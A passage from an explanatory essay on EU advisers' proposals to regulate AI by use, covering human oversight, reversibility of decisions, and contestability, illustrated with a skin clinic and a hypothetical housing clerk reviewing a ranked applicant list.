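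But the advisers would regulate capable AI according to how it is used. They would let lower-risk applications develop faster, and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a use is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act and avoid weakening existing laws. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, because overseers can't check much if they know only what the supplier tells them.

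It is useful to consider whether a decision can be reversed as well as what is at stake. The skin clinic can do this by having a nurse check the biopsies the program cancels but not its routine bookings, and nobody has to decide how intelligent the software is.

The advisers want to protect "human agency", but one decision may affect the agency of several people. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants. She can change the list, but 40 minutes is too short to check it properly. Even if she had a whole day, applicants still couldn't tell her what the software had missed. The GDPR's right to contest a decision gives them a way to do this, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mostly gives powers to the clerk.
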